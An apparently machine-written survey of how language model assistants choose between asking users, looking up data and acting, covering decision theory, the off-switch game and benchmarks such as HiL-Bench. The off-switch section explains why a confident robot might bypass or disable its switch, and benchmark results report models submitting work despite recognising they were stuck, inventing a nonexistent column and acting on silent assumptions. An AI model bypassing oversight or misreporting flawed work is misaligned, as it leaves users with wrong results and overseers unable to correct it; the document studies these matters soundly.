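# Clarifying Questions and Autonomous Data Retrieval in Language Model Assistants

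## What an assistant can do when a request lacks information

A language model assistant is a program that takes a request in ordinary language and either answers it or carries it out with other software, such as a search engine, a file system or a booking database. People seldom write down everything the assistant needs. For example, a traveller who types "move my flight to a later one" doesn't say whether "later" means the same evening, the next morning or any time after a meeting ends, and only the traveller knows which. The request also doesn't say which later flights still have seats or whether the ticket allows a change. The traveller probably doesn't know either, but that information is in the airline's booking system.

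*Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks for a later flight. One assistant sensibly asks about the traveller's preference, but then asks for a ticket number that it could have found with its own tools, so the task stalls. Another retrieves the reservation and the available flights but never asks what "later" means, and makes the wrong booking. A successful assistant asks about the preference and checks eligibility and availability in the system. The example illustrates the difference between user-side information, which only the user can supply (a preference, an intention, a fact nobody recorded), and world-side information, which is available in files, databases, tools or on the web.

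Li and colleagues sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, by the kind of information missing. They found that 89.1% concerned the world and 10.9% concerned the user. On those figures, an assistant that always asks the user would usually be asking the wrong party. These proportions partly reflect the setting, because a customer-service agent can consult a full database of orders and reservations, and no such database exists for somebody who wants help with a wedding speech.

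Besides asking and looking things up, an assistant can guess, openly or silently, leave out whatever depends on the missing fact, or stop.

| Response | With the flight request | What the traveller learns before the booking changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and wait | Asks how late, and changes nothing until the reply comes | That the choice is still open |
| Look it up | Reads the booking, the fare rules and the free seats | Only what the assistant reports |
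| Proceed on a flagged assumption | States that it takes "later" to mean this evening, then rebooks | The guess, though perhaps too late to object |
| Proceed on a silent assumption | Rebooks for this evening as if the traveller had asked for that | Nothing |
| Leave the part out | Explains the fare rules and never mentions the change itself | Nothing about the omission |
| Stop | Reports that it cannot choose a flight, and ends | That the work remains undone |

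Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) derived a similar list in *AgentHabit* by comparing 408 transcripts of models working on everyday tasks. They distinguish assistants that ask and wait from those that give an answer and ask at the same time. Their example of a silent assumption is a travel plan that presumes a car when the user relies on public transport, which the user may discover only after booking accommodation. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of deep research agents (systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations), uses a coarser scheme based on whether the agent asked, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising the gap. Both schemes are based on visible behaviour, so a system that noticed the gap but said nothing is grouped with one that missed it, and the user is no better off in either case.

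### Missing, ambiguous and contradictory information

Requests fall short in different ways. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, a test for agents that write software and database queries, separate three, and their database examples are easy to follow:

- Missing information: a question asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a set of motor races, and nothing defines how short a quick stop is.
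- Ambiguous information: a question asks for "countries in the Middle East", and people draw that list differently.
- Contradictory information: a question asks about schools in northern California and then names schools in southern California.

The flight request is ambiguous as it stands. It would lack information if the traveller had two bookings and did not say which to move, and it would be contradictory if the traveller named a replacement flight that leaves earlier than the current one.

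Missing information is probably the hardest of these to notice. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that a careful reader can find the competing readings of an ambiguous request in its text. A missing fact leaves no such trace, and users rarely know what a model lacks. The model can still write a confident answer by assuming a value it never asked for.

Papers define "underspecified" differently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* uses the word only for requests with missing information, as does *LHAW* (2026), a method for removing details from long tasks in a controlled way. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies it to any request that, even with its context, does not determine the actions the user wants. This wider definition is more practical because an assistant faces the same choice whether a fact is missing or a phrase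 has two meanings. It also takes context into account. For example, "Move my flight" is complete for a traveller with one booking and a standing preference for evening departures, but not for a traveller without them.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also classifies information by what it is about. It distinguishes the goal (what the finished work should be), the context (which inputs, sources and procedures to use) and the constraints (what the agent may touch or do), and makes each of them ambiguous or missing in turn. One task replaces a precise request for a line count with a request for a suitable summary, which makes the goal unclear. Another replaces the name of the authoritative sales data with a mention of "available sources", which makes the context unclear. A scheduling task removes a constraint by deleting the sentence that forbids access to certain profiles. A missing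 constraint is risky because the work can go ahead without it. If the traveller's employer caps fares and the request doesn't mention the cap, an assistant can complete a rebooking that looks good but breaks the rule.

### Tool calls, the agent loop and retrieval

A language model can only produce text, so it needs a tool to search for flights. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes how this works. The model's input describes each available tool, when it applies and how to call it. The model then writes a call that gives the tool's name and parameters, such as a route and a date. The surrounding program executes the call because it holds the code, the service addresses and the passwords. The program can then include the result in the model's next input, and the model uses that input to write its reply or another call.

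In an agent loop, the model repeats this process. It reasons about what to do next, calls a tool and reads the result until it judges the task complete. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer et al., 2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness, which is the code that builds the inputs, runs the tools and keeps the loop going without a person directing each step. In the flight case, an agent might read the reservation, check the fare rules, search for seats and change the booking in one loop before the traveller sees a response.

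Retrieval can also happen without the model deciding to look anything up. In the original, narrow form of retrieval-augmented generation, a developer prepares a document collection in advance. Software cuts the text into chunks, and an embedding model turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The same embedding model turns each incoming question into a vector. The system then finds the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's and adds them to the language model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. As Weber notes, the language model plays no part in the retrieval, so it receives whatever the search finds, even if the question needed different documents or none.

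In autonomous retrieval, the model has search engines and databases as tools and decides whether to search, what to search for, and when it has enough information. When a user asks for a later flight, for example, the model chooses which lookups to run without anyone requesting them. Deep research agents are the most developed case. How well models make these decisions has to be tested by experiment.

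Asking the user can also be a tool. Trinh and colleagues give their agents a function, ask_human, that takes a question as text and returns an answer as text. In the tests of Song and colleagues, "ask user" is one of four tools, alongside web search, a program that runs Python code, and a tool for finalising answers. An agent with such a tool can search, discover a gap, ask about it, and continue the same task. The tool also makes the user another source the agent can query, like a database, though a question takes up a person's attention and a lookup usually does not. If the model never calls the tool, the user receives no question, even when the task needs one.

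Whether an assistant should look up data or question the user first depends on the request. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on simulated shopping, music and other everyday apps, uses the request "return the shirt I bought last week". The agent can't tell that it needs to ask which shirt until it opens the order history and finds several. Li and colleagues would settle doubts about the user's goal first, because the right lookup may depend on the answer. That is often true with flights, since tonight's seats are no use to someone who wants to travel tomorrow.

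### Clarifying questions, approval requests and notices

Chen and colleagues extend the shirt example, which shows that an assistant may contact a user for different reasons. Asking which shirt to return is a clarifying question. If the user also wants the shirt in a larger size and the shop has none, the assistant has to report that the goal can't be met and ask for a new goal, perhaps a refund. If the size is in stock but the price has gone up, and the user had asked to be consulted in that case, the assistant knows what to do next but needs permission, so its question is an approval request.

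These contacts give the user different kinds of control. A clarifying question lets the user set the goal or choose among courses of action while the choice is still open. An approval request lets the user veto one action the assistant has already picked. The user can also reply with a new instruction, as Chen and colleagues stress, but has to think of it unprompted. Whether the user can spot a mistake depends heavily on the request's wording. "Change your booking to the 21:40 tomorrow?" would show the traveller that the assistant has misread "later", but "Allow the booking tool to run?" would not, so the traveller could approve the mistake without seeing it. A notice afterwards informs the user but gives them no say in the action. How useful it is depends on whether the airline will undo the change and at what price.

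Software does not always separate approval requests from clarifying questions. Developer documentation from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes one mechanism that handles both, and the developer's program must check which it has received. Benchmarks also differ in how they count approval requests. Huang and colleagues define clarification as an explicit request for task-relevant information or permission, so approval requests raise their clarification rate, whereas Chen and colleagues would put them in a separate class. Rates from the two benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable.

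*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent's autonomy by the user's role, which can be, from least to most autonomous: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Roughly, clarifying questions make the user a consultant, approval requests an approver, and notices an observer. The idea predates language models. VentureBeat's *We keep talking about AI agents* describes an older ten-level scale of automation. At level 6, the computer gives a person limited time to veto an action, and at level 9 it informs the person only if it decides to. An assistant that silently makes an assumption about a flight is near the high end of this scale, even if it asked permission for every tool it used.

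### From clarification in search to agents

Researchers studied clarifying questions well before assistants could take actions such as making bookings. The earliest work on dialogue and question answering that Trinh and colleagues list is from 2018. Two test sets from 2020 became reference points: ClariQ, on clarifying questions in search conversations, and AmbigQA, on questions with several defensible answers. In such work, the missing information was usually a detail that the wording of a single question left unclear. A wrong guess led to an unhelpful answer, which the user could read and reject.

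Retrieval in language models developed separately. In 2020 Patrick Lewis and colleagues described retrieval-augmented generation, which let a model answer from documents outside its training data and let readers check the answer against them. By 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues had described the reason-and-act loop, in which the model directs its own searches and use of other tools. At first, products kept the user closely involved. Weber surveyed 22 systems, mostly from vendors' documentation, and found that those sold as "copilots" typically performed one visible step at a time for the user to confirm or correct. GitHub still explains that its programming assistant is called a "copilot" rather than an "autopilot" because a developer should review the code before running it.

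By 2025 and 2026, vendors were relabelling their products as agents. Weber finds that the design changed too, from single steps that the user confirms to multi-step plans where the user sees only the outcome. Her sample is small and was classified by one person, so it shows that the change happened but not how common it is. The coding agents of four large providers now share the same basic loop, and several products let the agent question the user during it. Given the flight request, such an agent can ask the user for the missing information or look it up. It can also act on a bad guess, which the search systems of 2018 could not do.

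### Simulated users and reinforcement learning

Testing an assistant that asks questions requires thousands of consistent answers. Most researchers get these from a simulated user, a language model that plays the person and holds the missing information. Chen and colleagues give theirs a fixed list of questions and answers. If the agent's question matches an entry, the simulated user gives that answer in natural wording. Otherwise, it deflects with something like "Please decide it yourself". They chose this design as a compromise between scripted users, whose messages arrive at set points whatever the agent does, and unconstrained ones, which can steer the conversation and make it unclear whether the agent or the simulator caused a failure.

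Simulated users make tests repeatable but somewhat less realistic. Song and colleagues, who modelled their simulator's writing style and feedback on real conversations, warn that agents behave quite differently when users withhold information or grow impatient. Three people rated 74 of the simulator's messages for naturalness, with a mean score of 4.55 out of 5. These ratings are good evidence that the wording is natural, but only weak evidence that a real person would know the answer to an assistant's question or take the time to type it.

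In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt (the score is called the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If only finished tasks are rewarded, a lucky guess scores as high as a good question. Li and colleagues therefore score each question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that the model assigns to the user's true goal. The score is negative if the reply lowers that probability, and zero if the model asks nothing. Trinh and colleagues reward a combination of precision, the share of questions that were relevant, and recall, the share of information gaps that the questions resolved. Li and colleagues trained their model with a simulated user that revealed details only when a question was precise and relevant. The model learned what works on that simulator, and real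 users, such as a traveller in a hurry, may be harder to question.

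## The decision theory of asking, looking up and acting

Whether an assistant should ask depends on how likely its guess is to be wrong, how bad a mistake would be and how much trouble the question would cause. To weigh these factors together, decision theory gives each outcome a number, its utility. An option's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The assistant should take the option with the highest expected utility.

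### Horvitz's thresholds

Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) applied this reasoning to office software that can act without a command. His test system, LookOut, read each email the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and draft an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

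Each option has two possible outcomes, because the user either wants the appointment or doesn't. Horvitz scored the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The values below are only an illustration:

| Option | User wants an appointment | User doesn't want one |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is p, acting is worth p, asking is worth 0.6 + 0.25p, and doing nothing is worth 0.8 − 0.5p. Doing nothing is best when p is below about 27%, asking is best between that and 80%, and acting is best above 80%. Once a designer has worked out these two thresholds, the software only has to compare its estimate of p with them.

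The thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz noted that an unwanted calendar window is worse for someone deep in another task, which raises the threshold for acting. A rushed user loses more when the software does nothing, which lowers the threshold. On a large screen, the window covers less of the user's work, and if that raises the value of an unwanted action from 0 to 0.4, the upper threshold in the table falls from 80% to 57%. If a question were annoying enough, the middle band would disappear, and the software would go straight from doing nothing to acting. LookOut's users could control how often it interrupted them by changing the utilities or setting the thresholds themselves.

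### The value of a question

Horvitz gave asking a utility of its own. Later researchers calculate it from what the assistant would do with each possible answer:

value of a question = average value of the best action after the answer − value of the best action now

The value of a question is the expected utility of choosing an action after hearing the answer, minus the expected utility of the best action without asking. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty for the user's effort from this value. Their assistant asks the question with the highest positive result and acts when no question has one. If an answer would reveal everything relevant to the decision, the question's value before the penalty is the expected value of perfect information, which is the most any question can be worth.

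Rao and Daumé (2018), in *Learning to Ask Good Questions*, used the idea to rank questions on technical help forums. When someone wants help with a setting on Ubuntu, a Linux operating system, it makes sense to ask which version of Ubuntu they have. The make of their wifi card is unlikely to matter. Asking whether they have one exact version of the kernel will probably get a "no", from which the helper learns little. Rao and Daumé score a question by taking each possible answer, multiplying its probability by how complete the post would be with that answer added, and summing the results.

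Their system found the ten most similar posts in a collection of 77,097 and used the questions people had asked there as candidates. Two experts judged the candidates for each of 500 posts. In 27.7% of cases, the system's first choice was a question that at least one expert had called the best, compared with 25.2% for a neural network that had the same information but did not do this calculation. However, the candidates included the question someone had actually asked under the post. When Rao and Daumé removed it, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant. The test was also imprecise because the experts seldom agreed on a single best question. The score leaves out the value of acting now and the burden of asking. These don't affect how questions about one post are ranked, but an assistant needs both to decide whether to ask.

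### The flight request in numbers

Suppose an assistant gives a 70% probability that "later" means this evening and 30% that it means tomorrow morning. A right booking is worth 100 to the traveller, a wrong one is worth −50, and asking a question subtracts 5. Booking the evening flight without asking has an expected value of 55. A truthful answer always leads to the right booking, so asking has a value of 95. The expected value of perfect information is 100 − 55 = 45, so asking is better whenever the question subtracts less than 45.

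| Option | Calculation | Question costs 5 | Question costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the likelier flight | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 50 | 55 | 55 |
| Ask, then book | 100 − cost of the question | 95 | 80 |
| Look up past trips, then book | 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 − 1 | 84 | 84 |
| Book the likelier flight and correct it if wrong | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 90 | 97 | 97 |

If the penalty for asking a question is 5, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 96.7% sure. The threshold is high because that penalty is small compared with the penalty for a wrong booking.

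The lookup in the table carries a penalty of 1 and makes one of the two readings 90% likely. Asking is still better when the penalty for a question is 5. If the traveller is in a meeting and that penalty is 20, the lookup is better. The two options are equal when it is 16. The simplest argument for autonomous retrieval is that it can be the best option even when it leaves the assistant less certain than a question would.

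In the last row, the traveller can correct the booking. If a corrected booking is worth 90, acting at once yields 97, which is more than asking yields. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) includes such corrections in its calculation, while earlier work on clarification generally left them out. In its method, REVOIR, a language model lists possible intentions behind a request and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to candidate questions and, where corrections are possible, the user's responses to candidate actions. It asks only if asking has the higher net value. On a set of ambiguous factual questions where the user could easily correct an answer, it often calculated no benefit from asking first.

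REVOIR also did well when the assistant could not try again. On ADAPT, a test of household tasks for users with unstated preferences, it satisfied 56–59% of preferences, against 44% for a model trained specifically to ask, while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat a version that always asked by around 6%, so that version's extra questions did not improve the results. The users in these tests were simulated.

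In practice, a mistake gets corrected only if the user notices it. If an unnoticed wrong booking keeps its payoff of −50, acting at once beats asking only when the traveller catches more than 95% of mistakes. The traveller is much less likely to catch that many if the assistant doesn't state its assumption, because they have no particular reason to check.

### Information gain and useless answers

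Many systems instead choose questions by information gain. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) define a question's expected information gain as the average fall in entropy about the user's goal once the answer arrives, and they use a version of this measure as a training reward. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has one bit. The 70–30 split in the flight example has 0.88 bits, which the traveller's answer reduces to zero.

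An answer can remove a lot of uncertainty without changing what the assistant does. Suppose the traveller has one of eight equally likely reasons for moving the flight, and none of them affects which flight is best. Asking for the reason would yield 3 bits, more than three times as much as asking about the time, but the answer would be worth nothing. Whether the lookup is useful depends on the penalty for asking a question. The lookup cuts the uncertainty from 0.88 to 0.47 bits, which leaves the assistant 90% sure. If the penalty for a question is 5, the assistant should still ask, and the lookup has added a penalty of 1 without making a difference. If the penalty is 20, the same lookup makes the question unnecessary.

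*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from image generation. If a user wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. Either answer would supply a missing detail, but the table probably matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a question has no positive value as information if the answer would not change the assistant's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. Asking for approval can therefore be worthwhile even when the assistant is certain what the user wants, because the reply changes what the assistant is allowed to do.

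Information gain can be calculated without putting a value on a wrong booking, but it ignores the stakes, as does a fixed rule such as "ask until 90% confident". Dong and colleagues compared their value-of-information method with several others in a guessing game where a correct animal was worth 1 and a correct medical diagnosis 10. The alternatives included confidence thresholds tuned separately for each penalty per question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, value of information scored 5.01 and the best tuned alternative scored 3.65. The best alternative changed with the penalty, which is a problem for a developer who has to choose one threshold in advance.

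### Several questions in a row

Most tasks offer more than one chance to ask, so researchers often model them as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The state, such as what the user wants, is hidden. The assistant sees only messages and tool results, and after each one it updates its probabilities for the possible states. It chooses actions to maximize expected reward over the whole task, including penalties for asking questions.

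Nobody can solve such a process exactly for open-ended conversation, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues simulate only one step ahead. This can miss questions that are worth asking only in combination. Suppose the traveller has two bookings, "later" could mean evening or morning for either one, all four possibilities are equally likely, and each question subtracts 30 from the value of the outcome. Any booking made now would probably be wrong, so doing nothing, at 0, is the best immediate choice. One answer would raise the value of booking to 25, which is less than the 30 subtracted for asking, so an assistant that looks one step ahead does nothing. Two answers would settle both times, for a value of 100 − 60 = 40. Pranav M R and colleagues likewise point out that a question with little value of its own can make a useful later question possible.

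Asking early prevents wasted work. If a task takes 20 units of effort and is useful under only one reading of the request, starting on a guess that is 70% likely to be right wastes 6 units on average, more than the 5 units a question takes. But waiting can make the question better informed or unnecessary. If a seat search takes 1 unit and has a 40% chance of leaving only one possible flight, searching first and asking only if necessary takes 4 units on average instead of 5.

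*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) turned this model into a test. The hidden state contains the full task and the user's current idea of it, which starts vague and becomes more specific during the conversation. At each turn the assistant either continues the conversation or commits to a task. In a separate thread, it ranks 15 candidate tasks, so the researchers can see its best guess without revealing the candidates in the conversation.

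When 14 models started from the vaguest requests, the task they ranked first when they committed was the right one 22% of the time in shopping, 28% in professional work and 32% in coding. People in the same setting reached 48%. GPT-5.4 committed after an average of one to two and a half turns. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, took six to nine turns but identified only 16% of the shopping tasks, so longer conversations did not help if the questions were poor. Dai and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, and they might do better with more reasoning.

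### The off-switch game

The same reasoning gives an AI system a motive to accept human oversight. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The robot can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational person who knows the action's value blocks it only if it would do harm, so a robot that waits for the person's decision avoids the bad outcomes without losing the good ones. The robot never does worse by waiting, and it does strictly better if it gives some probability to both good and bad outcomes. Its gain over the next best option is the smaller of the average benefit it would lose by switching itself off and the average harm it would cause by acting without waiting.

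In the flight example, the traveller would approve the evening booking 70% of the time and otherwise refuse it and keep the old flight, which is worth 0. Waiting for approval therefore has an expected value of 70, before subtracting anything for the interruption. That is 15 more than acting at once. The clarifying question added 45, because its answer identifies the right flight as well as ruling out the wrong one.

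The gain disappears when the robot is certain. If it is certain and the person sometimes makes mistakes, it does better by bypassing the person. The gain can also disappear when the robot is unsure but the person is a poor judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs follow a normal distribution, they derive the balance exactly:

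gain from waiting = σ²r − |μ|c

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the robot's belief about the action's value. The term r measures how strongly the person's approval rises with that value, and c is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. Uncertainty is a reason to wait only if the person's decisions reflect what is good for them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so their result does not support making a system as unsure as possible. Extra uncertainty made the robot more willing to wait but less useful, particularly when it had many actions to choose from.

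They also point out that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information in the game. A robot with other sources might have reason to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide alone. Autonomous retrieval is a mild version of such a source. After the lookup in the flight example, the gain from waiting for approval falls from 15 to 5, so a moderately annoying request would no longer be worth making. On this reasoning, an assistant that gets better at finding things out has less reason to consult the user, and it matters more that its confidence is justified.

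### Errors in probabilities, costs and answers

These calculations need calibrated probabilities, meaning that readings the assistant considers 90% likely are right about 90% of the time. Suppose it is 98% sure the user wants the evening flight, but the true probability is 70%. It books at once and expects a value of 97, but the true average is 55, which is 40 less than asking would give. Underconfidence does much less harm, because an unnecessary question loses only 5. An assistant with doubtful confidence estimates should therefore lean towards asking when questions lose little value and mistakes lose a lot.

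Dong and colleagues found their models reasonably calibrated when guessing animals but less so in medical diagnosis. Their method also did badly when the penalty for asking was high. At 0.20 per question, it scored −0.96, while an assistant that asked nothing scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method should do no worse on average than acting at once, so the models probably overestimated what they would learn from asking. More reasoning may not correct such errors. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning agents asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort increased.

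Researchers usually guess how much a question burdens the user. Dong and colleagues assign every question the same penalty, though they acknowledge that human effort is harder to model. A fifth question in a row is probably more annoying than the first, and a question about something the user has at hand is easier to answer than one that requires finding a document. The burden also depends on timing. Horvitz measured how long people read an email before opening the calendar, and used the results to delay LookOut's offers until the user was likely to be ready.

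Answers can be wrong too. In the flight example, if the assistant takes the traveller's answer at face value, asking beats acting only while fewer than about 27% of answers are wrong. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes a stronger assumption. In its formulation, chance fixes the value of the action, and the person knows that value while the robot doesn't. But an agent that has just read twenty files may know more than the user about what the action will do.

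Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, examine this case with an assistant that is about to run code to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer has version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is written for the old version or the new one. All four combinations are equally likely:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
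|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the assistant always waits for approval, the user can judge only by the version and approves when it is 2.0, so the average payoff is 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and waits for approval only with new code, the average rises to 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore acts without consulting a perfectly rational user half the time, even though they share the same objective and asking has no penalty.

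The result changes if the assistant can pass on everything it knows. A user who learns which code it is can approve only the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that an assistant able to communicate its whole observation can leave the decision to the user without loss. Partial communication is less dependable, and in some of their games it makes the best policy defer less often. An approval request that states what the assistant has found can therefore be much more useful than one that only names the action.

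## Benchmark tests of whether assistants notice gaps and ask

To test whether an assistant notices missing information, researchers need to know what is missing, so most create the gaps themselves. They take a task that models can already solve, delete or blur part of the instructions, and keep the original details as the answer to a question the assistant might ask. They then compare the same model's results with complete instructions, with incomplete instructions and nobody to ask, and with incomplete instructions and a simulated user it can question. If a model solves 90% of the tasks with complete instructions, 5% with nobody to ask, and 40% when it can ask, it could have solved many more in the last case by asking the right questions.

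Ordinary benchmarks can't measure whether an assistant notices missing information and asks for it. SWE-Bench and HumanEval, widely used sets of programming tasks, supply complete instructions and score only the finished work. Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, point out that an agent that guesses a missing requirement correctly scores as well as one that asked. Asking can lower the score, because nobody is there to reply. If a request has two equally likely readings, an agent that picks one passes half the time, while an agent that stops to ask never passes. Many benchmarks also use a measure called pass@3, which counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds. An agent that picks a reading at random on each attempt then passes 87.5% of the time. Developers who choose models by these scores will tend to choose ones that guess confidently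 instead of asking.

### HiL-Bench and gaps that appear during the work

HiL-Bench (April 2026), the source of the "quick pit stops" question, has 300 tasks. Half are software repairs, and half are questions the agent must answer with an SQL database query. Trained annotators planted 1,131 gaps, usually three to five per task. Of these, 42% are missing information, 36% are ambiguities and 22% are contradictions. Each gap had to be realistic, make the result wrong if unresolved, and be impossible to settle by searching or guessing. For example, annotators could not use an unstated number of retries, because an experienced developer would guess three. A task qualified only if reference models passed it at most 5% of the time without asking and at least one model came close to 90% once it had all the answers.

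Many of the gaps become apparent only when the agent explores the code or the database. To check this, Elfeki and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the database tasks without tools for inspecting the data. It resolved 11% of the gaps, compared with 63% when it had the tools. An assistant that asks all its questions before starting work would therefore miss most of the gaps.

The agent asks questions through the ask_human tool. A fixed language model compares each question with the list of planted gaps and returns the stored answer if the question matches one, or "irrelevant question" if it doesn't. The model rejects questions that are too broad and answers only one gap at a time, even if a question covers several. When people checked its decisions, its precision was 97% and its recall 91%, so it sometimes rejected a reasonable question.

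The main score, Ask-F1, combines question precision (the share of questions that were relevant) with recall (the share of gaps resolved):

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which stays close to the lower of the two. Suppose an agent resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%. An ordinary average would give it 44%, but its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. The score treats all gaps as equally serious and all irrelevant questions as equally annoying, so it doesn't measure whether a particular question was worth the user's time. This matters less in HiL-Bench than it would elsewhere, because any unresolved gap in a HiL-Bench task makes the result wrong.

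| Model | Tasks | Solved with full information | Solved with the choice to ask | Recall | Precision | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | SQL | 87% | 5% | 15% | 25% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | SQL | 86% | 17% | 23% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | SQL | 89% | 34% | 60% | 47% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | SQL | 91% | 38% | 62% | 62% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Software | 72% | 3% | 26% | 69% | 1.5 |
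| GPT-5.4-Pro | Software | 64% | 2% | 31% | 61% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Software | 88% | 7% | 38% | 57% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Software | 69% | 12% | 36% | 28% | 4.7 |

With full information, the models solved 86–91% of the database tasks and 64–88% of the software tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask, they solved at most 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. These are pass@3 figures, so the success rates for a single attempt would be lower. On the database tasks, Ask-F1 ranged from 18.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. The published Ask-F1 scores for the software tasks range from 28.2% to 41.6%, which is two to four points lower than the scores calculated from the published precision and recall.

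All-or-nothing scoring explains part of the collapse. An agent with an independent 62% chance of resolving each of four gaps resolves all four in only 15% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 38% chance of doing so at least once, which matches Claude Opus 4.6's result on the database tasks. The same calculation gives 34% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, again matching its result. A model can therefore find most of the gaps and still fail most of the tasks. GPT-5.4-Pro passed far more often than this calculation would predict from its 23% recall, probably because the gaps it resolved were concentrated in a few tasks.

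All four models resolved fewer than half of the gaps in software tasks. Elfeki and colleagues suggest that models have learned so much about common engineering practice that they fill a gap with the usual solution, even when the project needs something else. Database questions depend more on one organisation's definitions, which makes a missing definition easier to notice.

A language model also sorted more than 3,600 failed runs by cause, and the causes differed between model families. The GPT models usually acted on a wrong assumption without detecting that information was missing, so being able to ask questions made little difference. In one run, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience to represent "stable economic conditions", even though the background documents stated that the column did not exist in the database.

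Claude Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. Among database failures where it pursued the wrong goal or invented something, this happened in 45% of runs where it had nobody to ask and 40% of runs where it could ask, though each group had only 20 runs. The runs where it could ask are better evidence that it failed to act on its doubts, because in the others it could not have resolved the gap.

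Gemini 3.1 Pro asked many broad questions about the databases, and more than half were irrelevant. Being able to ask still helped it on database tasks, but not on software tasks. With nobody to ask, 28 of its 50 tool-use failures on the databases were stalls, in which it explored the database but never ran the decisive query, compared with only 3 of 17 when it had ask_human.

Elfeki and colleagues tested whether training helps by using reinforcement learning on Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with 120 tasks from one domain at a time. The model received 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also received points equal to the share of gaps it had found. Its precision, recall and success rate all rose on 30 held-out tasks per domain. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, but by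 less than training on the same domain did.

The transfer suggests that the model learned something general about when to ask, but 30 tasks is a small test, and all the gaps came from the same annotation process. The reward also implicitly weighs the user's attention against the value of finding gaps. In a task with four gaps, a question increases the expected reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new one. A model that maximised this reward could ask several useless questions for each useful one, which might suit a patient colleague better than a busy customer.

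### Detecting a gap, asking about it and using the answer

An agent can fail a task with missing information because it doesn't notice the gap, asks a poor question, or gets a good answer and doesn't use it. In *AMBIG-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested these steps separately. They used a language model to shorten 500 real software bug reports, and a second model with access to the full report played the user.

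In the detection test, agents received either a full or a shortened report at random and could ask questions. A good agent would ask only about the shortened reports. The instructions either mentioned neutrally that the agent could ask or told it that asking was critical to success.

| Model | Missed gaps, neutral prompt | Needless questions, neutral prompt | Missed gaps, strong prompt | Needless questions, strong prompt |
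|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 31% | 30% | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
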